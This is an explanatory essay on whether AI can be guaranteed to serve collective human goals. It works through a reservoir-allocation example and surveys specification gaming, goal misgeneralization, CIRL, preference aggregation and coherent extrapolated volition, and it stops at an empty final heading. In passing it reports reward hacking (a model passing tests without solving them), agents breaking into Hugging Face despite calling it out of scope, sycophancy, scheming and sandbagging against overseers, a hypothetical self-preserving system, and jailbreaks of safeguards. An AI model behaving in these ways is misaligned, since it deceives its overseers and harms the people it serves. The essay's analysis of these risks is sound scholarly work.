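# Can AI be guaranteed to serve collective human goals, or only approximately?

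## The question, and what would count as a guarantee

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Those people may be a single user, the company that runs the system, or everyone it affects. Serving a group is harder than serving one person because its members want different things and have usually never settled what they want together. Researchers disagree about whether any method could guarantee that a system serves such a collective goal, or whether an approximation is the best possible. Some of that disagreement is mathematical and some is political, but a fair amount comes from people using "guarantee" and "approximation" in different senses.

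Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the classic statement of the worry that machines might pursue purposes we don't want, before that worry had a name, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He was thinking of machines that learn, such as the checkers programs of his day, which could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on a war game with badly chosen scoring rules might win on points and destroy the country it was supposed to defend. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

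Wiener applied this only to machines that people cannot interrupt in time, because the action is too fast and too hard to reverse. An owner who sees the bottles piling up and can switch the machine off does not need much of a guarantee.

According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), the phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016 among researchers concerned with very advanced future systems. Other academics and the AI companies then adopted it and broadened its meaning. Jha and colleagues find that the term now covers three ideals: that a system reliably does the task its developers intend, that its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that a powerful future system does not take control away from people. These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements helps with the task and may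 reduce misinformation, but it also makes the model more competent, which someone worried about takeover would consider a drawback unless safeguards come with it.

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of alignment, that an AI's goals, values and behaviours should match what its creators or operators intend. They then observe that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. In practice, much of the research therefore aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" rather than at its goals or values. This narrower aim is sensible, but it leaves open whose intentions count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value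 Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without also saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. The alignment target is whatever answers those questions, such as an instruction, one person's intentions or a population's preferences.

### A reservoir with three claims on it

Suppose a farming company owns a reservoir and hands control of the gates to an AI system. The reservoir starts the 26-week dry season with 2,600 units of water. Each week the system can release up to 100 units, which it divides among the farm's irrigation canal, a pipe to the nearby town and the river below the dam. The town needs 10 units a week for drinking water. The river needs 20 units a week to keep alive the fish that fishers downstream depend on. The farm can use as much as it gets.

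The company is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system and gives it its tasks. The town and the fishers give it no tasks but live with the results. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which its goals fit those of society more broadly, counting everyone affected. A reservoir system could have direct alignment but no social alignment.

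Engineers usually write a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, rather than writing out what such a system should do in every situation. Training then pushes the system to raise that number, which here might be tonnes of crop harvested. Training produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose gate settings given the water level, the date and the forecast. Tonnes of crop are a proxy, a measurable goal standing in for the one people care about. They are a passable proxy for the company's prosperity but a very poor one for the valley's.

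### Stating the wrong goal, and learning the wrong goal

The reward function can be written badly. If it counts only this year's tonnes, the best policy may drain the reservoir by autumn and leave nothing for spring planting, which the company did not want either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it specification gaming when a flawed reward function or flawed training data gives the system incentives that conflict with its designers' wishes. Wiener's bottle factory is an example. Bengio and colleagues describe a recent case in programming, in which a system wrote "let's hack" and then found solutions that passed the automatic tests without solving the problems.

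Even with a correct reward function, a system can still learn a goal different from the one stated, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simple example. Designers rewarded a game-playing agent only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but collecting the coin and going to the end had earned the same score in every situation the agent had met.

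Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) report a more telling experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, avoiding obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this task, whereas the agent that competently pursued the wrong goal had a large negative score. For this reason, Shah and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where the system is still capable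 of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other goal.

More varied training sometimes fixes the problem. In another of their experiments, agents in a small grid world collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended. But the researchers knew which situation had been missing from the shorter episodes. A reservoir system trained only on wet years might learn to keep the canal full, because a full canal and a healthy river go together in those years. Its owners might not discover that the two goals differ until the first drought.

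Shah and colleagues treat the specification in such cases as correct, while *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes these cases to underspecification, because several goals fit the specification equally well on the training data. The disagreement seems to be mostly about whether the training situations count as part of the specification. On either view, a flawless reward function is not enough.

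Both dangers arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots usable. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward function that predicts which answers people will like, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well on it. The reward function is a proxy because it predicts approval, and people sometimes approve of flattery. Bengio and colleagues note that such training can teach a chatbot to pander to a user's opinions. Wrong learning also occurs in RLHF. Shah and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, which was meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless but whose behaviour fitted the goal of being informative even when that was harmful. RLHF also combines many people's preferences into one reward function,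 whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Three questions

Asking whether an AI can be guaranteed to serve collective goals runs together three questions that have different answers and different kinds of evidence.

*Does a collective goal exist?* The company, the town and the fishers would each rank the possible water plans differently. One ranking may deserve to be called the valley's own, or there may be only three conflicting rankings. Bengio and colleagues call disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but note that institutions routinely handle disagreement through procedures that people accept, such as voting.

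*Can a system learn the goal?* Even if the valley has a goal, the system has only indirect evidence of it, such as complaints, votes, water bills and the habits of people who have adapted to shortage. Different goals can fit the same evidence, as getting the coin and reaching the end of the level did.

*Can anyone verify that the system pursues it?* In engineering, verifying a system means establishing that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. A system can have information about what people want and still act against it, so having that information does not show that the system meets its specification. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a recent case in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent described the attack in its output as "outside intended scope", noted that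 its peers were doing it, and continued.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish verification from validation, which means checking whether the specification meets the needs of users or society. The distinction matters in the reservoir example because engineers could prove that their system always supplies the town, and the river could still run dry because nobody had included the fishers' needs in the specification.

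The questions are partly independent. Even if the valley has no complete collective goal, its residents may still agree that the town must have drinking water, and that requirement can be written down and checked. Großmann stresses that even when a target is well defined, it may be impossible to show that a system meets it. He adds that harm alone does not prove misalignment. If an earthquake cracks the dam, the town will go without water even under the best system imaginable. Unless people set the target beforehand, they can call any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards, and then no evidence could count in a system's favour.

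### What "guaranteed" can mean

An unconditional guarantee is a proof that a property holds in every case, with no assumption about the world that could turn out false. Such proofs exist for programs considered as mathematical objects. For example, one could prove that the reservoir program never computes a total release above 100 units. But a claim about how much water is actually released also depends on gates, gauges and weather, and no proof can establish how those will behave.

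A conditional guarantee holds if its stated assumptions are true. For example, the town can be guaranteed its water if a filter sits between the AI and the gates. Each week, the filter allows water to go to the canal or the river only if, after the town has received its 10 units, at least 10 units would remain for each later week of the season. Suppose the reservoir holds at least 10*k* units with *k* weeks left, counting the current one. The town takes 10, and the filter blocks any other release that would leave less than 10(*k* − 1), so the next week also starts with enough for the rest of the season. Since the season starts with 2,600 units and the town needs 260 in total, the town gets its water every week, whatever the AI proposes.

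The proof is valid, but it assumes that no water evaporates or leaks, that the gauge is accurate, that the gates work as commanded and that the town never needs more than 10 units a week. If 5 units a week evaporate from a reservoir already down to its reserve, the town runs short even though the proof contains no error. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole proposal on guarantees of this type, which hold relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. Under the proposal, the model should cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. For the reservoir, that could mean reserving 15 units a week instead of 10.

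A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the error is at most some amount ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε at 5 units and δ at 0.01, the claim would be that there is at least a 99% chance that the town falls short by no more than 5 units over the season. Such guarantees usually have conditions too, such as next summer's weather resembling the weather on record. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver to step in. They say one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles if conditions stay the same, but conditions may change, since human drivers could start driving more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Even the "probably" is weak, because a car that failed on average once per million miles would still finish such a test without a failure about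 37% of the time.

Guarantees also differ in which systems they cover. One kind requires a method that can certify any AI system, while another requires a proof about one system that engineers designed with the proof in mind. The best-known impossibility results are about the general method. For sufficiently expressive programs, the problem is undecidable, meaning no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Großmann, who thinks alignment cannot be guaranteed in general, grants that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. The town's filter, which took one paragraph to set out, worked because it did not depend on how the AI worked inside.

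It also matters whether a guarantee covers all inputs or only typical ones. Covering typical inputs may be enough when the only threat is weather, but not when a farmhand has learned that one particular false gauge reading opens the canal. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. They also judge that formal verification and other methods for putting quantitative bounds on behaviour cannot yet give strong assurance about the most advanced systems.

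Much of the apparent conflict in the literature is resolved once these senses are separated. Großmann denies that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. Dalrymple and colleagues propose guarantees relative to a world model and a specification. Both could be right, and the remaining question is how good a world model people can build.

### What "approximately" can mean

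"Approximately aligned" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to the system's values, meaning that the numbers it assigns to outcomes are close to those people would assign. It can refer to its behaviour, meaning that it mostly opens the gates as an ideal system would. Or it can refer to welfare, meaning that people end up nearly as well off as they could have been.

Small differences in an agent's goals can correspond to large differences in its actions, or the reverse, even though the two are closely linked. Korinek and Balwit describe goals and actions as two views of the same thing, because a fully specified goal in a given environment also determines what an agent will do, unless several actions serve the goal equally well. They also insist that what the agent does is what ultimately matters to the person delegating a task.

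A system can fall short first in its behaviour. Suppose the right plan gives 70 units of water to the farm, 10 to the town and 20 to the river, and the system releases 71, 10 and 19. It has misplaced only one unit in a hundred, but the fish die. Or suppose it follows the right plan exactly in 25 weeks out of 26 and sends the town nothing in the other. An evaluator who counted correct weeks would give it 96%.

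Now suppose the system has an error in its values and, for simplicity, that the fish have no threshold. After the town has its 10 units, 90 remain. On some common scale, each unit is worth 1.00 in the canal and 1.02 in the river. The system has learned everything correctly except that it values a unit in the river at 0.99, an error of about 3%. The ideal system would send all 90 units down the river, but this one sends them all through the canal to the farm. Although the two systems do opposite things with the water, total welfare is 90 instead of the best possible 91.8, a loss of about 2%.

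That the loss stayed small was no accident. Write *V*(*x*) for the true worth of a plan *x* and *W*(*x*) for the system's estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε on any plan. If the system picks plan *y* and the best plan was *z*, then

*V*(*y*) ≥ *W*(*y*) − ε ≥ *W*(*z*) − ε ≥ *V*(*z*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the system chose *y* as the plan with the highest estimate. So the loss is at most 2ε. But the argument needs the estimate to be close on *every* plan. An estimate that is close only on average may be far too high for a few plans, and a system that searches for the highest estimate will tend to pick those.

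Even the reassuring 2% figure is for the valley as a whole, and the fishers got no water. Whether that outcome was nearly as good as the best one depends on how much their loss counts against the farm's gain. That in turn depends on whether the valley has a collective goal and, if so, what it is.

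## Narrower definitions: doing what the operator wants

Much technical research sets aside what the valley wants and studies only whether a system does what the person or organisation running it wants. Korinek and Balwit point out that this smaller problem remains when the target is society, because people must still convey a goal to the system and get it to act on that goal. Researchers have defined the smaller problem in several ways that sound alike but differ in which systems count as aligned.

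### Behaviour, motive and a shared reward

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a solution to the agent alignment problem as "a policy producing behavior that is in accordance with the user's intentions". The policy takes everything the agent has done and observed and gives probabilities for its next action, so it covers situations that have not yet come up. The environment alone does not determine what counts as success, so the agent has to learn that from the user, through demonstrations, scores, comparisons or some other channel.

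Their method fits a reward function to the user's feedback and trains the agent on it, as RLHF does. They argue briefly that a suitable reward function exists, because if aligned behaviour is possible at all, some reward function makes it optimal. This doesn't show that training will find that function, and they assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They don't claim a guarantee. They think complete trust in a system is impossible but also unnecessary, since it is enough to be confident that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

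Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead defines alignment by motive. Under his 2018 definition, which Korinek and Balwit quote, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property intent alignment and contrasted it with a system that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. A system that misunderstands its operator can still be intent aligned, just as a devoted assistant can buy the wrong groceries. However, it is difficult to say what "trying" means for a machine. The reward function used in training does not settle the question, since the agent that ignored the coin had been rewarded only for getting it.

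*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines alignment as a game between a human and a robot. The game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and a parameter *θ*, which encodes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value of *θ* is, but only the human sees the actual value. In each round both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), where *s* is the current state and *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions. The robot therefore works to maximize the human's reward before it knows what earns it. Sharing the human's reward is different from copying the human's desires. A robot that watches its owner go to the coffee machine every morning should learn to bring its owner coffee, not to want coffee itself.

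The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a human makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot watches her, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple 1 − *θ*, with *θ* equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose *θ* is 0.49. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each reduces the reward from her turn by 0.02 but raises the reward from the robot's turn by 4.1.

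More generally, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − *θ*), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. When staples are the more valuable item, she therefore does better with one of each if

92(1 − *θ*) < 51, that is, if *θ* > 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. A robot that assumed she was simply making what she liked best would expect her to make one of each only when *θ* was exactly 0.5, so it would misread her.

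Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, in which a robot learned to navigate a grid. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that collected the most reward. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally.

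The game still has one human, who knows what she wants and never changes her mind. To use the best pair of policies, she and the robot must also coordinate beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. They mention a group of humans with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. They also hold that misalignment in AI comes entirely from people knowing something that the machine doesn't, because anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. Experiments by Shah and colleagues count against this, since their agents trained on correct rewards and still learned the wrong goal.

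The same system can meet one of the three definitions and fail another. Suppose the reservoir system drains the reservoir because it believes the company wants the largest possible harvest this year, when the company really wants to farm there for decades. The system is intent aligned but mistaken. Leike and colleagues would not count it as a solution, because its behaviour goes against the company's intentions. In the CIRL game, draining the reservoir could have been the best move given what the system knew, but only if it had weighed the chance of being wrong and the value of asking first.

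Suppose another system cares only about not being replaced and correctly calculates that perfect water management is always the way to avoid replacement. It satisfies the definition by Leike and colleagues but fails Christiano's. If it would act against the company in some future drought, it would fail both definitions, but an engineer who had seen only its behaviour so far could not tell the two cases apart.

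### What the operator wants

Even with a single operator, "what the operator wants" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets. The table lists each one with a case, usually Gabriel's, where it differs from the next.

| Target | The system does | Where it parts from the next target |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and it does |
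| Expressed intentions | what I intend it to do | A farm manager sincerely intends to save water but opens the canal every hot afternoon |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows that I prefer | A person with an addiction keeps choosing what harms her |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | A person who knows all the facts and reasons well still wants to hurt himself |
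| Interests | what is objectively best for me | Stealing would make me better off, but I have no right to steal |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | |

No target is best on every count. Instructions and behaviour are observable, but people who have lived with deprivation may come to want very little, and a system that served their revealed preferences would keep them deprived. Serving people's interests avoids that problem, but it requires somebody to decide what is good for them.

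Most of this concerns one person and one machine. Gabriel moves from interests to values partly because interests alone don't determine how to weigh one person's claims against another's. For example, it could be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person even if doing so prevented violence and served society's interest. Gabriel proposes that groups should settle such questions through principles chosen by a fair process. Narrow definitions of alignment mostly use the goals near the top of the table, which are instructions, intentions and preferences.

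### One word, competing priorities

Jha and colleagues identify three ideals, *task reliability*, *social judiciousness* and *takeover avoidance*, which differ both in what researchers are aligning and in what they are aligning it to. Task reliability concerns a model's measurable behaviour on tasks, and a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Social judiciousness concerns a system in use, judged by its effects on society. Takeover avoidance concerns what a very capable future system optimises for, and the system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Task reliability is close to what Leike and colleagues want, but unlike Christiano's definition, it treats incompetence alone as misalignment.

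Training a model to make fewer false statements, or hallucinations, brings these ideals into conflict because they differ on what causes harm. When a model does its task badly or repeats misinformation from its training data, the harm comes from incompetence, and the remedy is to make the model more competent.

But people worried about takeover expect harm from a competent AI pursuing the wrong goal. If a more accurate model also understands its own situation better, it may be better able to scheme against the people overseeing it, or to deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

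Jha and colleagues haven't shown that reducing hallucinations increases the abilities needed for scheming, and they list how often it measurably does so as a question for future research. They do have an observed case of a different conflict, in which training can raise a model's scores in mathematics while its tendency to make things up gets worse. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5.

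Even rare conflicts between the ideals are enough to prevent a guarantee under one meaning of "alignment" from carrying over automatically to another. Jha and colleagues grant that some measures, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, may serve several ideals at once. But they argue that even outside evaluations, which everyone might welcome, can test for the wrong thing. For example, an auditor may test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the pressing worry is demographic bias. They leave it to those who think the ideals mostly agree in practice to provide evidence. That seems a little quick, since their paper doesn't establish that serious conflicts are common either.

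### Serving the operator at everyone else's expense

The conflict that matters most for collective goals is simpler, and it arises even when a system works perfectly. Social alignment differs from direct alignment by taking into account externalities, by which Korinek and Balwit mean effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation.

In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and the system increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system left out something he cared about. If he learns of the polarisation and keeps using the system, it has direct alignment and the failure is social. The system's code and effects on users could be the same in both cases.

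Direct alignment can fail at three steps. The operator may not work out the right goal or may not convey it properly, or the system may not turn it into the right actions. Social alignment changes the first step, because the goal must come from everyone affected.

Suppose the farming company got all three steps right. It wants only the largest harvest it can get this season, with 300 units of water left for spring planting, and the system understands this perfectly. Over the 26 weeks, the system sends 2,300 units down the canal and keeps 300 in the reservoir, leaving the town, which needed 260, with no drinking water. Supplying the town would have taken about 11% of the farm's water. The system has still met all three technical definitions: the company's intentions are satisfied, the system was trying to satisfy them, and it maximised the company's actual reward.

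A kinder owner would have told the system to supply the town. Korinek and Balwit accept that direct alignment with a perfect altruist would also be social alignment, but an altruist who is wrong about what society prefers becomes a dictator. The town would therefore depend on the owner knowing what it wants, as well as on the owner's goodwill.

Korinek and Balwit require a socially aligned system to respect only the comparisons on which society generally agrees, not a complete ranking of everything society might want, which they consider unattainable in practice. If nearly everyone in the valley puts drinking water ahead of extra irrigation, the system violates social alignment when it leaves the town dry. If people are divided over whether the fish matter more than the harvest, drying up the river may not be a violation. Some externalities are also allowed, such as a company taking its rival's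 customers where society accepts competition. This makes social alignment much easier to achieve, but it gives no guidance on the most contested choices.

### Whether to keep the definition narrow

One reason to keep the definition narrow is that people can test it. A system that does only what its developers want is logically the same as one that does nothing they don't want, but Jha and colleagues point out that checking performance on a fixed task is usually much easier than checking for every possible way of going wrong. For example, the company can weigh its crop, but nobody can list everything that might harm the valley.

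This argument works better for definitions based on behaviour than for intent alignment, because nobody can directly observe what a system is trying to do. The operator's intentions are also hard to define. Großmann notes that an intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. A fair test therefore requires the company to say beforehand which of these it means.

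The other reason is that a narrow definition leaves political decisions to institutions. Leike and colleagues set aside the questions of whose preferences count and how to trade them off, and claim that their method works with any ethical view or legal framework, given enough feedback. Engineers can then make systems follow instructions while courts and legislatures decide which instructions are acceptable. Few people would want a programmer to decide how much water the fishers deserve. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research has tended to focus on a single operator, but says this work may be a step towards social alignment.

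Gabriel doubts that the two jobs can be separated so cleanly. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, much as utilitarianism does. It is less obvious how to make it respect rights, which forbid some actions however much good those actions would do. The engineers' choice of method might therefore limit which values a legislature can later impose. This is a concern for complicated rights, but the town's right to 10 units a week is simple enough for a filter on the gates to enforce, however the system was trained.

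Critics of narrow definitions reply that institutions often fail to deal with the externalities engineers leave to them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that the technical focus helps developers evade accountability. Korinek and Balwit distinguish between operators who break existing norms, whom better enforcement could stop, and new capabilities that cause harms no existing norm covers. For example, if the reservoir's old hand-operated gates always leaked enough water to keep the fish alive, nobody will have needed a law about the river, and the fishers will have no rule to invoke when a system that wastes no water replaces them.

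## Collective goals as what people want, now or on reflection

If no law protects the river, a system that is supposed to serve the whole valley needs another source for its goal, and the obvious one is what the people who live there want. Some definitions of a collective goal use what people want today, while others use what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer.

### Adding up what people want today

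On the simpler definition, the collective goal is some combination of everyone's present preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this "preference aggregation". They say that current alignment methods typically work this way, and they think it is a mistake.

The collective goal depends heavily on how people's preferences are combined. Suppose 2,000 townspeople and 60 fishers rate two water plans from 0 to 10. One plan keeps the river flowing, and the other dries it up to water the town's gardens. The townspeople give the river plan 5 and the garden plan 6, and the fishers give them 10 and 0. The garden plan wins on total score, by 12,000 to 10,600, but the river plan wins under a rule that protects whoever would be worst off. Somebody has to choose the rule, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining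 rankings meets every condition one might reasonably want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make the more basic objection that preferences represent people's values poorly. Economists and AI researchers usually assume they can describe a person's preferences by giving each outcome one number, its utility. That only works if the person can compare any two outcomes, and often people can't. Suppose a fisher has no preference between keeping the river and receiving $50,000. If she valued them equally, another $100 should make her prefer the money. If she still has no preference, single numbers can't describe her preferences, because the river would need the same utility as both $50,000 and $50,100, although she prefers more money to less.

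Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with ranges, or with several numbers at once. If the river's value to her runs from 30 to 70 and the two payments are worth 50 and 50.1, neither payment clearly beats the river. This method describes her preferences better, but it gives a system no highest score to look for. The system can at most avoid plans that she clearly ranks below another.

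A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Two residents might both put the river first, one because he sells fish and the other because her family has always lived beside it. Their rankings would be the same, but an offer to replace the income from fishing would satisfy only him.

Maximising preferences also gives no way to decide which preferences ought to count. If the farm's owner would enjoy seeing the fishers ruined, that enjoyment goes into the total with everything else.

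Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards for its role, which the people affected would negotiate. The reservoir system would be judged by standards for a good water manager, not by the sum of what everybody wants. They describe their arguments as brief and not decisive. The case for abandoning preferences altogether seems weaker than the case against reducing them to one number, since the people negotiating the standards would presumably be guided by their own preferences.

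### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known definition based on reflection comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was asking what goal to give an AI far more capable than people. He starts with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B. The proposal extends this idea from Fred to humanity:

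1. The AI models the minds of the people now alive, in enough detail to estimate how their wishes would change.
2. It works out what they would want with more knowledge and more time to think.
3. It allows for what they would like to change about themselves. Suppose Fred decides to kill a man named Steve, supposedly because Steve is dangerous but really out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
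4. It extrapolates people together, because they change their minds by dealing with one another.
5. It estimates how reliable the results are. *Spread* means that a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable. *Muddle* means that it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
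6. It acts where the extrapolated wishes *cohere*, meaning that many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The rule also deliberately requires much more agreement to steer humanity into a particular future than to prevent one. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying it.

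Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave their options open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

Yudkowsky intended this as a starting procedure that would work out what procedure people would rather have, then replace itself. By the time he released the final text, he had begun to doubt that the rules about agreement belonged in the starting version, because a requirement to compromise could block a switch to something better. His doubt extended to the rule about holding back, which is the most reassuring part of the proposal.

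He also declined to build in any rights. He accepted as "a real possibility" that a selfish 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. In his view, programmers who ruled this out would be taking over the world on behalf of their own morality. He would let them refuse to run the system or give someone an off switch, but not adjust the result. The town's drinking water would therefore be safe only if the extrapolated wishes protected it.

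### Hard cases

Gabriel's case of people who have learned to want little is awkward for a definition based on present preferences. If the town has lived on 6 units of water a week for a generation, its residents may ask for only 6, and a system that delivers 6 fully satisfies their preferences. Extrapolation helps if they would ask for more after learning how other towns live. But it has to start from people as they are, since Yudkowsky insists that nobody can use a wiser self's judgment to decide what counts as wiser. Residents who have learned to expect little may not wish to be people who expect more. Growing up together with neighbours who never went short might change that, but it isn't guaranteed to.

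People who are not yet born have no present preferences, so they count only as far as the living care about them. Coherent extrapolated volition also starts with the people now alive and lets their extrapolated wishes decide whom else to include. Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem with infants. A six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the adult it will become, and extrapolating from the infant alone might produce something no parent would recognise. He therefore gives other people's wishes some influence over what happens to the infant. The unborn have no minds to extrapolate from, so the extrapolation can use only other people's wishes.

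Those wishes may never agree. In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding points out that some people think the ideal future population is zero and others that it is very large. Both camps include philosophers who have thought about the question for years.

The third hard case is that what people want may depend on which arguments they hear first. Suppose Ana, who lives in the town, is undecided about the river. She hears that the fish will never return once they are gone, and that the farm employs half the valley. Whichever argument she hears first convinces her, and she then finds flaws in the other. She knows the same facts either way but wants different things, so "what Ana would want if she knew more" has no single answer, and with ten arguments there would be 3,628,800 possible orders to consider.

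Yudkowsky's procedure would treat this as spread. If some orders lead Ana to favor the river and others the farm, the AI gives her extrapolated wish little weight and relies on conclusions that don't depend on the order. That seems sensible when a question can wait, but the reservoir's gates have to be in some position every week, and if they stay shut, the fish die. For decisions like this, somebody must decide which position counts as holding back, and that choice may settle the dispute.

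### Whether even one person's values give an answer

Vinding, who writes about ethics, thinks the problem arises even before anyone tries to combine different people's preferences. A single brain can't hold enough information to have precise preferences about the present world, let alone about every future dilemma. He gives the example of our ancestors ten million years ago, who had no preferences about space colonisation. We may likewise have none about states of consciousness we can't imagine.

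Vinding also doesn't think that extrapolation fills the gap, because small changes in what a person knows can reverse their view. He switched from classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, to negative utilitarianism, which puts reducing suffering first, after encountering a modest number of new arguments. He compares "idealizing" someone's preferences to calling the evolution of human DNA an idealization of our ancestors' DNA. In both cases, the result depended on what happened along the way and was not already contained in the starting point.

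The argument about information is weaker than it seems, because a short rule can settle endless cases. Anyone who has learned to add can work out sums that nobody has ever written down. Similarly, "the town drinks first" settles who gets the first 10 units in every future drought, even ones nobody has imagined. But people hold many such rules, and these conflict in new situations. Which rule they follow may then depend on wording, mood or the order of the arguments, so Vinding's point about small changes still holds.

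The best reply is to accept this and aim for less, and much of that reply is already in Yudkowsky's essay. He allows that there may be nothing humanity can be said to want, in which case the project should fail visibly. He guessed that people would want emergency help from the AI, not a plan for their whole future. The AI would then need a solution that is good enough across the range of wishes people might have, but it wouldn't need to predict anyone's wishes exactly. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposal.

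Vinding argues the other side, but he also thinks people can still build coarse rules into machines as a compromise between strongly opposed values. He thinks nothing better is possible. So the disagreement is largely about how much such rules can cover. People would probably still support a rule that nobody goes without drinking water if they reflected longer or heard the arguments in a different order, but they probably wouldn't still support the same exact split of the remaining water between the canal and the river.

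### When the system changes what people want

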